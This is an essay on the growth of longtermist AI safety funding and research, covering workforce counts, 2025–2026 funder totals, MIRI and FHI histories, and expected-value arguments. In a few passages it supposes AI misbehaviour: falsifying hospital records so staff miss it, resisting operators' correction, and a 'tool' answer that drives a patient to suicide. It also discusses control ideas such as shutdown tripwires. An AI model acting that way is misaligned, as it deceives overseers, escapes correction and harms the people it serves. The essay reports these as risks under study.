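# Why longtermist research and funding grew despite uncertainty about advanced AI

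## What the longtermist ecosystem is and how large it has become

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the word around 2017, though parts of the idea are much older. The usual argument is that future people matter morally as much as people alive today, that there may be far more of them, and that people living now can affect how those lives go, or whether they happen at all.

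Longtermists focus mostly on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count as such a loss, but a war that killed a hundred million people and left the survivors able to rebuild would not. The longtermist ecosystem is the network of donors, research institutes and training programmes that has formed around these risks since 2000, especially risks from advanced AI. Many of its members belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Many effective altruists are not longtermists, and EA donors also spend heavily on fighting malaria and improving the welfare of farm animals.

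Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Donors often prefer the term transformative AI, which means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, because it leaves open how such a system would work internally. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI. The counts below mostly cover AI safety work concerned with catastrophe.

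Much of the reasoning in this field runs on expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor has $1 million and two options. Spending it on malaria nets would almost certainly save 200 lives. Spending it on a research project would have a one in ten million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kall all eight billion people alive, which is 800 lives saved in expectation. If the chance is really one in a hundred million, the expected figure drops to 80, fewer than the nets would save. Counting future generations would enormously increase the project's expected value. But the donor can't determine by experiment which probability is right, and the project might even make matters worse. Deep uncertainty is a state in which neither the possible outcomes nor their probabilities can be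 stated with confidence.

Uncertainty about advanced AI has two parts. Pathway uncertainty is not knowing how or when developers will build AGI. Somebody funding safety research in 2005 could not tell whether AGI would come from hand-written logical rules, a simulated human brain or networks trained on large amounts of data, and research fitted to one design might be useless for another. Behavioural uncertainty is not knowing what a superintelligent system would aim for or do. Suppose developers train such a system to raise a hospital's survival rate. It might treat patients better, send the sickest elsewhere, or falsify the records in a way the staff wouldn't think to check. Even developers who knew exactly how to build the system might not know which to expect.

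Donors funded the field and researchers joined it before anyone had settled either matter. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest donor in the field, began funding AI safety in 2015. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalled in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the early grants felt "highly speculative at the time" and that the funder lacked both talent and strategic clarity. He also wrote that it still had no single theory of how to make AI go well, and was funding a range of work that looked good across many possible futures. The explanation for why donors gave and researchers changed careers depends partly on how much the field grew, and when.

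### The workforce

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) contains the most careful public head count of the AI safety field. McAleese counted full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half-time count as one. For 2022 he had estimated about 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. For 2025 he estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. The total grew from roughly 400 to 1,100 in three years, or about 40% a year.

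McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and then visited their websites to estimate staff numbers. Where only some staff worked on safety, he guessed the fraction. The technical list has 70 organisations, 67 of them still active, and more than half of them have five FTEs or fewer. Growth was slow from 2010 to 2020 and fast afterwards. An exponential curve fitted to the technical FTEs rises by 21% a year over the whole period. The curve he drew in 2022 implied 484 technical FTEs for 2025, but he found 604.

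The count misses academics who do safety research without using the label, as well as many Chinese groups. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, pointed out under the post that McAleese had really measured the number of people working at AI safety organisations. The researcher said his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, but the list gives 10. McAleese agreed that the figure is a proxy.

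What counts as AI safety research also changes over time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety topic. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because it had become standard practice in machine learning. Counts of safety researchers exclude most people who now use the method, perhaps rightly.

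There is also overcounting, mainly of non-technical staff. McAleese gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge 25 FTEs, but a member of the centre replied that perhaps a quarter of its work bears on the governance of transformative AI. The 2022 count had given it about four, after similar complaints. The 2025 list also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which are better known for work on the present-day effects of AI. About 250 of the 489 FTEs in the non-technical table belong to organisations that already existed before 2022, when the estimate for all non-technical work was 100. Some of those organisations did hire, and *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that governance funding rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Still, a good part of the fivefold increase probably comes from counting more broadly, so the doubling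 of the technical workforce is the more reliable result.

### Donations in 2025 and 2026

The best overview of funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running table kept by Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects publicly. The figures below come from the 1 November 2026 edition.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Funder backed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409M | $1B | Own plan |
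| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that controls OpenAI | $0 | $250M | Estimate from announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $200M | Target in old hiring material |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | Own plan, as an upper limit |
| Astralis Foundation | British and Swedish pooled fund | not given | $100M | Own plan, with over $60M in hand by August |
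| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Fund of Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35M | $64M | Recommendations in its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | New joint grant round for several donors | $0 | $45M | Own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | ~$15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
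| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | $0 | $11M | Ten months of grants, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin fund of the investor Jan Beckers | not given | ~$10M | €50M pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | Open funding platform | $6M | $8M | Ten months of grants, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Mostly money left in the old fund |
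| **Sum** | | **about $566M** | **about $1.85B** | |

On these figures, donations more than triple from 2025 to 2026, while Coefficient Giving's share of the total falls from 72% to 54%.

Some of the money is counted twice. Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot, which makes its own grants to individuals. The Tactical Opportunities Fund sends part of its money through Manifund. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, most of its last $2.8 million went to applicants through Lightcone Commons, so that money appears in two rows. Manifund's compilers do not think the repeats change the overall picture, and this holds at least for the small funders. Even if every dollar from BlueDot, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund were a repeat, removing them would lower the 2026 total by $68 million, or less than 4%.

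The weak entries are a larger problem. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $1 billion in grants over a year, Fortune (2026) reported in March, but that sum also covers disease research and other programmes. In June the foundation described more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience" as close to final, and Manifund's compilers based their $250 million figure on that amount. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of those grants. The figure for Longview has already changed once. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) listed $350 million, because the running total on Longview's website had risen from $89 million to $266 million in half a year and the compiler doubled the increase. This was risky, since one big gift can produce such a jump. The present figure of $200 million is a target that Longview stated in a job advertisement and has since taken down.

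If both funders are excluded from both columns, the total still rises from about $506 million to about $1.4 billion, so the steep rise does not depend on the guesses. However, the table counts commitments as donations, and recipients will spend many of the 2026 sums over several years, so actual spending will rise more slowly than the table's totals. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) includes examples such as more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

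Manifund also keeps a database of past grants called Trace. *Announcing Trace* put the recorded total at $2.8 billion when the database launched in August 2026, and by November the total was $3.5 billion. The data are rough. Manifund warns that AI software assigned most of the cause labels and that the totals for funders who publish nothing are guesses. Even with a wide margin of error, the donations expected for 2026 are large by comparison. They equal about half of the recorded total, although the database goes back to 2007 and already includes many grants from 2026.

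### What the Coefficient Giving figures include

Because one funder makes up so much of the total, it matters that several different numbers circulate for its giving in 2025.

| Figure for 2025 | Grants included |
|---|---|
| $157M | Technical AI safety team only |
| $324M | Public list of the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, which also covers governance and policy |
| $351M | Commitments to technical safety, security and field-building |
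| $409M | The $324M above plus $85M from the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund |
| Over $1B | All causes, including global health and farm animals |

Field-building is spending on people, training and institutions rather than directly on research results, and it explains much of the gap between the top and the middle of the table. The last $85 million is the debatable part of Manifund's figure. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund for work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, including projects that strengthen the EA movement. A grant for an EA conference may well bring people into AI safety, but it is less clearly an AI safety grant than one to a laboratory working on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

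The public list also leaves out some grants, which makes the total too low. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* estimated that it might then have been missing up to half of the funder's 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. Manifund's compilers see another sign of gaps, because the $351 million exceeds the $324 million for the whole AI fund. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since some field-building grants belong to the Opportunities Fund and would not be in the $324 million anyway. Several large grants from 2026 are certainly missing, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The $409 million total therefore uses categories that are too broad but also omits grants, and nobody outside the funder can say how far these errors cancel out.

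In a description of its catastrophic-risk teams, Coefficient Giving expected to move around $1 billion in 2026 across AI and biosecurity together. By September it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building alone, and more than $150 million to biosecurity. It had committed $352 million in August, as much as in all of 2025. Berger had warned in his March letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, so the acceleration seems to have exceeded the funder's own plans.

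### Donations beside industry spending

These sums are small compared with what technology companies spend. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. The expected donations equal about 0.26% of the 2026 total, compared with about 0.14% in 2025, so donations have been growing faster than the companies' capital spending, though from a far smaller base.

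A quarter of one per cent is not safety's share of all spending on AI. Capital spending buys data centres that serve every kind of customer, and the donors' total leaves out safety work paid for by companies and governments. McAleese lists about 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, and about 135 FTEs in total at British, European and American government AI bodies. The ratio does show why donors regard the field as neglected. Coefficient Giving says it funds work on catastrophic risks partly because few people and little money go to it relative to the stakes. By that reasoning, the field's small size is a reason to fund it, even when nobody can say precisely what the money will achieve.

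### Longtermist money and AI safety money

Nearly all the totals above are for AI safety, which is not the same as longtermism. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years, and thinks it might kill the people alive today, has enough reason to fund safety research without considering the distant future. Coefficient Giving gave reasons of this kind for speeding up in September 2026: shorter timelines and the prospect of new donors, for whom it wanted the field to be ready.

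Berger came to the funder to research global public health and was at first somewhat sceptical of its work on AI, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. In his own letter, he says he changed his mind because AI kept improving after he had expected it to slow down, and he does not cite the number of future people as a reason.

The work has also become more technical. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, foundational and strategic work falls from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rises to about 60%. An engineer can test models for dangerous behaviour without holding any opinion about the moral weight of distant generations. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, between 2017 and its closure, and *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*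 announced a successor named after a technology. The new name is weak evidence of a change in philosophy, since the outgoing managers did not describe one and partly blamed institutional friction over certain kinds of grant.

Longtermist money also goes to causes other than AI. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and Longview runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy. SFF gave 86% of its 2025 money to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, but Manifund's table includes SFF's whole $35 million.

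So the donors in the table cannot be sorted neatly into longtermists and others. But Schmidt Sciences, which also funds research that accelerates AI capabilities, and the OpenAI Foundation are clearly outside EA and longtermist philanthropy. Together they gave $10 million of the $566 million in 2025, under 2%. Their share for 2026 would be about 15%, nearly all of it from the unconfirmed estimate for the OpenAI Foundation.

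The earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes the same pattern: apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time. AI's growing fame had not yet brought in much money from new donors. The later edition qualifies this a little, because Beckers's fund had arrived, as had Astralis, which draws on more than a dozen donors. But most of the money still comes from people who decided to fund this work years before ChatGPT, when there was far less evidence to base that decision on.

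## The Singularity Institute and its successor MIRI

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was one of the first organisations to ask donors for this kind of money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, founded it in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins. He then began to fear that future systems might become superintelligent and endanger humanity. From 2005 the institute operated in Silicon Valley and concentrated on that danger, which AI researchers largely ignored at the time. It also ran the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI that began in 2006 with money from the investor Peter Thiel. In December 2012 the institute sold the conference and its own name, and a month later it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

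The Singularity Institute was tiny for its first decade. Its 2009 budget was $541,080, and a thief took $118,803 that year. Staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that expenses were around $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, while some of the institute's fellows worked only for room and board. Spending reached $1.65 million in 2015 and slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, according to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), although the 2020 figure included the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. The research staff grew by eight between the end of 2017 and the end of 2019.

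### The case for starting early

The institute's argument is easiest to follow in the summary by its best-known critic. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* in 2012. As Karnofsky (2012) understood it, the argument went like this:

1. Somebody may build a computer vastly more intelligent than humans within 20 to 100 years.
2. It will probably have a utility function, which is a rule that scores possible outcomes, and it will act to get the highest score.
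3. It will be powerful enough to reshape the world, and humans will not be able to stop it.
4. Its utility function must therefore be "Friendly", meaning reasonably compatible with what humans want.
5. Without great care it will be unfriendly, because the things humans value are a tiny part of what a system could aim for.
6. So researchers need a theory of Friendliness before the first such system exists.

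The institute's staff thought the work was urgent. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a system that could stop its operators from correcting it might make their first serious mistake permanent. The staff also thought that the theory might require mathematical breakthroughs that take a long time. If the work took 30 years and AGI arrived 15 years after its design became clear, researchers who had waited for the design would finish 15 years too late.

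It was hard to know what to work on in the meantime. In a 2011 exchange with Karnofsky, published by GiveWell, the donor Jaan Tallinn said he wanted to see tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if its behaviour strayed from expected norms. He admitted that there was an "unknown gap" before anyone might need them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

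### Karnofsky's objections

GiveWell (2010) had already called the risks from AI enormous but judged the institute a weak opportunity for donors. The 2012 essay explained that judgment at length.

Karnofsky thought that even a "Friendly" superintelligence would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched one on, even if it had a formal argument that the system's goals were safe and had persuaded 100 of the world's best-qualified people to check the argument. The formal definition of safety might fail to capture what the programmers meant, or what they meant might itself be disastrous. Even with good goals, the system might have a false picture of the world. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers have spent decades proving that systems are secure and still find errors in the proofs or in the definition of security. The institute's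 own reasoning supports this objection, because it is unwise to rely on an untested theory if there is no second attempt.

Karnofsky's alternative was "tool AI", which would calculate the best action for achieving some goal, as an agent does, but display the result instead of carrying out the action. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the user can ignore. He believed that most software already worked this way, that AGI probably could too, and that people could use a tool AGI to test ideas about Friendliness before anyone built an agent. He complained that the institute had simply assumed AGI would be an agent.

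He also thought the scenario depended on too many assumptions all being true. To use invented numbers, six independent assumptions that are each 80% likely have only a 26% chance of all being true (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). He particularly doubted that there would be a sudden jump to AGI. Specialised AI might first change the world so much that the old theory became useless, and he compared some of the institute's work to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Or developers might find that making a system intelligent and making it behave well were largely the same task. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant. Overall, he concluded that the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would increase the risk of extinction.

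The rest of the essay criticised the organisation, which had few publications, few impressive endorsements and, in Karnofsky's view, an unearned belief in its own superior rationality. Its staff seemed to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on the theory they called crucial. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no statement from either endorsing the institute's specific views. Thiel, a major early donor, seemed to want faster innovation in general, so he may have funded the institute for reasons other than the argument above.

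Some supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes justified a donation even if the institute had only a tiny chance of success. He rejected this argument and noted that Yudkowsky and other prominent people at the institute did too. They thought the danger was likely enough to act on without multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous value.

### The institute's replies

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that a tool AI sounds safe only when described in English. A programmer would have to specify mathematically what counts as a good answer, and could get this wrong. Yudkowsky repeated a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is certain and close because it correctly predicts that the patient will commit suicide on reading this, which it counts as removing the disease at no cost. Requiring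 answers to be accurate would not rule out this answer.

If a system recommends a DNA sequence that it predicts will cure cancer, its users may be unable to verify the prediction, so they would have to trust the system much as they would trust an agent. Yudkowsky added that plenty of software acts without human approval, from fuel control in cars to high-frequency trading. His main conclusion was that building a safe tool would take nearly the same expertise as building a safe agent, so the institute's work would not be wasted.

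Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, answered the other points in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He wrote that a Friendly AI team would not bet blindly on one approach, and that part of its job would be to learn which kinds of research were likely to stay relevant. He also argued that companies and armies would have strong reasons to build agents, so one careless team could undo the caution of several others. He largely accepted the criticism of the institute's past competence. He said it was hiring a bookkeeper, and that it had focused on building a movement because it lacked the money and the mathematicians for a research team.

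Later events support parts of both positions on tools. Chatbots that mainly answered questions became widespread before agents did, which is closer to Karnofsky's picture. But developers then turned the same kind of model into agents because customers wanted them to carry out tasks. Muehlhauser's answer about relevance was weaker, because he promised that the team would recognise the right research without explaining how it could do so before anyone knew what AGI would look like.

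### Open Philanthropy's grants

Karnofsky later made AI a priority at Open Philanthropy, which gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and published an unusually frank account of the decision. MIRI had submitted five recent results from "Agent Foundations", its main mathematical programme. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics helped review them. One of the results was unpublished, and the academics did not see it. A program officer also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

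Most reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, with one paper a clear exception. The funder compared the combined output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work with its staff. If that was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence of poor research, and donors had no easy way to find out whether the research was good.

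Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years but still gave MIRI a smaller one. It doubted its own assessment, because few people were qualified to judge the work and Christiano, the adviser with the longest experience of the subject, tended to be the most optimistic. It also wanted more researchers and a wider range of approaches in a field that had few of either, and it wanted to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early. The staff thought any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible. Open Philanthropy thus treated its uncertainty about the research as a reason to make a moderate grant, where many funders would have refused.

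The grant was MIRI's largest up to then, and it followed a $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave another $3.75 million over three years, and in the announcement it recalled its earlier doubts. It added $2,652,500 over two years in 2019, on the recommendation of a committee for supporting effective altruism, and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. The four grants total about $14.6 million. By 2020 MIRI depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, which provided $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million that MIRI listed as support received that year.

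### A research agenda chosen before the technology

MIRI is a good case for studying the drawbacks of uncertainty about how AGI would be built, because it committed itself to a research programme before the likely route was clear. According to a strategy conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky's next task was to describe open problems in Friendly AI, while colleagues organised workshops for technical researchers. Much of the work that followed was about logical uncertainty, or how confident a reasoner should be in a mathematical statement it has no time to prove. A reasoner asked for a very distant digit of pi might give each possible digit a one in ten chance, but harder cases need a general theory. Another topic was how a system can reason reliably about computations similar to its own, as it would have to before modifying itself.

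MIRI's research agenda did not depend on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. This could have been an advantage, since a general theory of reasoning might apply to any AI design, but Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that it would. In 2016 they strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since become developers' main approach.

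MIRI tried to adapt by announcing a machine learning agenda in May 2016, alongside its mathematical one. But in 2017 it started a new programme. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, thought the most important part was the search for foundations of AI that would be easier to align and would not rely on gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction used in deep learning. MIRI kept most of this work private.

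In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that it was scaling the work back after less concrete progress than expected. Soares did not know whether the cause was the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, but he thought the work was too slow given how soon AGI might arrive. His admission does not cover all of MIRI's mathematics, some of which continued, and it does not prove that deep learning made the theory irrelevant. But MIRI's choice of path made its deadline much harder to meet, because anyone who wants to replace the dominant technology has to finish before others build AGI with it and then persuade them to switch.

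MIRI's spending was modest by later standards. Longterm Wiki, a partly machine-written reference site and so a weak source, puts it between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year for 2019–2023, which fits MIRI's own figure for 2020. Five years at the upper end would total less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. The greater sacrifice was probably researchers' time, since very few people worked on alignment full-time in those years. Because the research was private, outsiders also had little chance to correct it or learn from its failure. MIRI was a reasonable hedge for a funder supporting several approaches, but MIRI itself was making a concentrated bet, since this research was its largest focus.

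### The turn to policy

In 2023, MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority, a change it announced in January 2024. Harlan (2024) explained in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, relatively speaking, more hopeful about policy. It now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems much better.

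In 2012 Muehlhauser called a worldwide ban unenforceable. He wrote that nuclear weapons need rare material that governments can track, but AI research needs only "a few computers". The success of deep learning weakened that argument. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Inspectors could find a project of that size more easily than a programmer with a desktop computer. Muehlhauser's other objection, that states and companies have huge incentives to build AGI, still applies.

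In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argued to a general audience that building superintelligence with current methods would put human survival at severe risk. The title expresses far more confidence than the institute's early case required. Uncertainty about what a superintelligent system would do can justify research on the danger, but asking every country to stop building one requires a stronger claim about how it would probably behave.

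### A failed bet or an early warning

Judged by its research, MIRI looks like a failed bet. Open Philanthropy's reviewers were mostly unimpressed, and MIRI's leaders gave up on their main project. Karnofsky predicted in 2012 that the theory would most likely be irrelevant, and so far he has been closer to the truth than MIRI's supporters.

The case for MIRI as an early warning depends on its influence. Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, traces modern alignment research to Yudkowsky and reports that many prominent researchers credit his writing, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that conversations with MIRI contributed to its decision to investigate risks from AI, a decision that eventually brought far more money into the field than MIRI ever spent. The popular writing that Karnofsky saw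 as a distraction from the institute's mission may have achieved more than MIRI's mathematical research.

Saying that MIRI created the field is still too strong, because the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell did much to bring the subject to mainstream researchers, and they had the academic standing that MIRI lacked. MIRI may even have slowed the subject's acceptance. Open Philanthropy believed in 2016 that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid of being associated with it. The researchers who now credit Yudkowsky are the ones he persuaded, and those he put off are harder to count because they went to work on something else.

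## The Future of Humanity Institute and the argument from the size of the future

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005, which gave researchers on existential risk a university affiliation. Its staff also developed an argument that many longtermists still rely on: the future could hold so many lives that even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing it is worth a great deal. The argument doesn't depend on knowing how AGI will be built, but it requires estimates of quantities that nobody has measured.

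### The institute at Oxford

FHI began as a three-year project funded by the entrepreneur James Martin through the Oxford school that then bore his name. The school gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million for 2012–2014, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of FHI's longest-serving researchers. At first FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they spent part of their time on whatever academic funders would support, such as a European project on the ethics of human enhancement.

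AI became a main subject at FHI partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). Larger grants followed. The European Research Council awarded €2 million for research on decisions under radical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the donation behind the 2018 grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI had passed $20 million, according to the EA Forum's entry *Future of Humanity Institute*, so FHI received more from this funder than MIRI did.

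FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its administrator, became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which started in 2012. Allan Dafoe's AI governance team grew into FHI's largest group and left the university in 2021 to become the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2006, FHI helped start Overcoming Bias, a group blog that led to the forum LessWrong.

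The philosophy faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy. He says staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend one small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. He also admits that FHI neglected university politics, misjudged how colleagues would take its messages and failed to reorganise as it grew. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* relies on Sandberg's report, so it does not independently confirm his account.

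Other press coverage focused on a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996, for which he apologised in January 2023, and on the charge that longtermist ideas descend from eugenics. The apology came too late to explain the hiring freeze, though the affair may have made the faculty less willing to renew contracts. FHI was not short of money, as it could not hire and so had not spent much of the 2018 grant.

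### Lives saved per $100

Bostrom set out the basic argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). A civilisation that had spread through space could support vastly more people than Earth can, so every year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives. Bostrom concluded that safety still matters far more than speed, because a delay of some decades would lose only a tiny fraction of a future that could last billions of years, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point would lose as much in expectation as a delay of ten million years.

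*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives a similar calculation for Earth alone. If Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸).

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives the most careful version of the argument. Strong longtermism is the claim that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. The two philosophers compared projects with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

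Their AI example has two inputs. They assumed at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as human extinction, and they assumed that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent it in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The reduction in risk is then

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 0.001 percentage points.

If a billion dollars lowers the risk by one in 100,000, each $100 lowers it by one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). Multiplying that reduction by the expected number of future lives gives the expected number of lives saved. The paper uses three estimates of future lives and makes the same calculation for pandemics and asteroids.

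| Expected future lives | What the estimate corresponds to | AI safety, lives per $100 | Pandemic preparedness | Further asteroid detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Ten billion lives a century for a million years, all on Earth | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |
| 10¹⁸ | A one in a billion chance of settling the solar system | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 |
| 10²⁴ | Main estimate, which allows for wider space settlement and conscious digital minds | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 |

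The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are weak. The authors deliberately set the 0.1% figure below the 1–10% they took as typical of expert judgment. The 1% figure for what a billion dollars would achieve is their own estimate, and they write that no hard quantitative evidence exists for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Astronomers, by contrast, can count asteroids and know what past searches cost. AI safety, the option in the table with the least evidence, is the only one that beats bednets on all three estimates.

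The conclusion can hold despite large errors, however. Even with only 10¹⁴ future lives, spending on AI safety would still do as much good as spending the same amount on bednets if its true effect were 4,000 times smaller than estimated. Supporters can therefore admit that the numbers are rough and still defend the conclusion.

Under this argument, donors who think no current project is good enough can still fund research to find a better one, or invest their money until one appears. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that a critic who says the far future is too hard to influence must show both that today's projects fail and that nobody is likely to discover one that works. Uncertainty then becomes a reason to fund research, and Open Philanthropy reasoned similarly about MIRI. The position is also hard to refute, because its supporters can always respond to one project's failure by searching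 for another.

The argument also requires people to value future welfare as highly as present welfare. At a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless series of equally good years is worth only about as much as 100 present years, so the distant future hardly counts. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting, but economists are divided on it.

The case for longtermist spending also depends on how much has already been spent, because the best opportunities may run out. An argument for spending the next billion dollars does not automatically justify spending the hundredth billion. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, they put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risks at under $30 million a year. The organization, now called Coefficient Giving, expects to commit more than 30 times as much in 2026. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish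 only a minimal form of longtermism, not more expansive versions.

### Thorstad's model

The 10¹⁴ estimate assumes that if humanity survives AI, it can expect to last about a million years. But many longtermists also think existential risk is very high, and Thorstad (2023) shows in *High risk, low reward* that these beliefs are in tension.

Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the chance of extinction in each century. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

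V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it secures v for this century and V for everything afterwards, and v + V = v/r. So the gain is

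fr × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because the risk level cancels out. A high risk means there is more danger to remove now, but also that humanity will probably die out soon afterwards. Even eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life.

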